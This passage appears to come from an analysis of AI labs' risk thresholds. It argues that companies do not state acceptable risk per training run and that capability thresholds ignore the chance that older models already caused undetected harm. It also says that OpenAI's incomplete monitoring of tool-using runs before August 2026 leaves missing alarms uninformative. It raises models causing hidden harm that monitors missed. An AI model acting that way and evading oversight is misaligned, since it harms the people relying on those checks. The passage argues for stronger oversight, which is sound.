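None of these practices follows the marginal rule, because the companies do not compare the gain from the next model with a stated probability and size of loss. Omitting this comparison may be sensible when the odds are so uncertain, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high. A company's standard would be much easier to judge if the company stated the largest risk it would accept from a training run, even if its estimate of the actual risk were rough.

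Capability thresholds also don't account for the legacy, which here is the chance that an older model has already caused hidden harm. They only govern what happens when a new model reaches a certain ability. Investigating past incidents and searching old activity records can reduce that gap. These checks are most useful soon after a new monitoring method becomes available, because it may reveal a breach that earlier methods missed. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all training and other runs in which models used tools, so the absence of alarms from the unmonitored runs is not evidence that they were safe.
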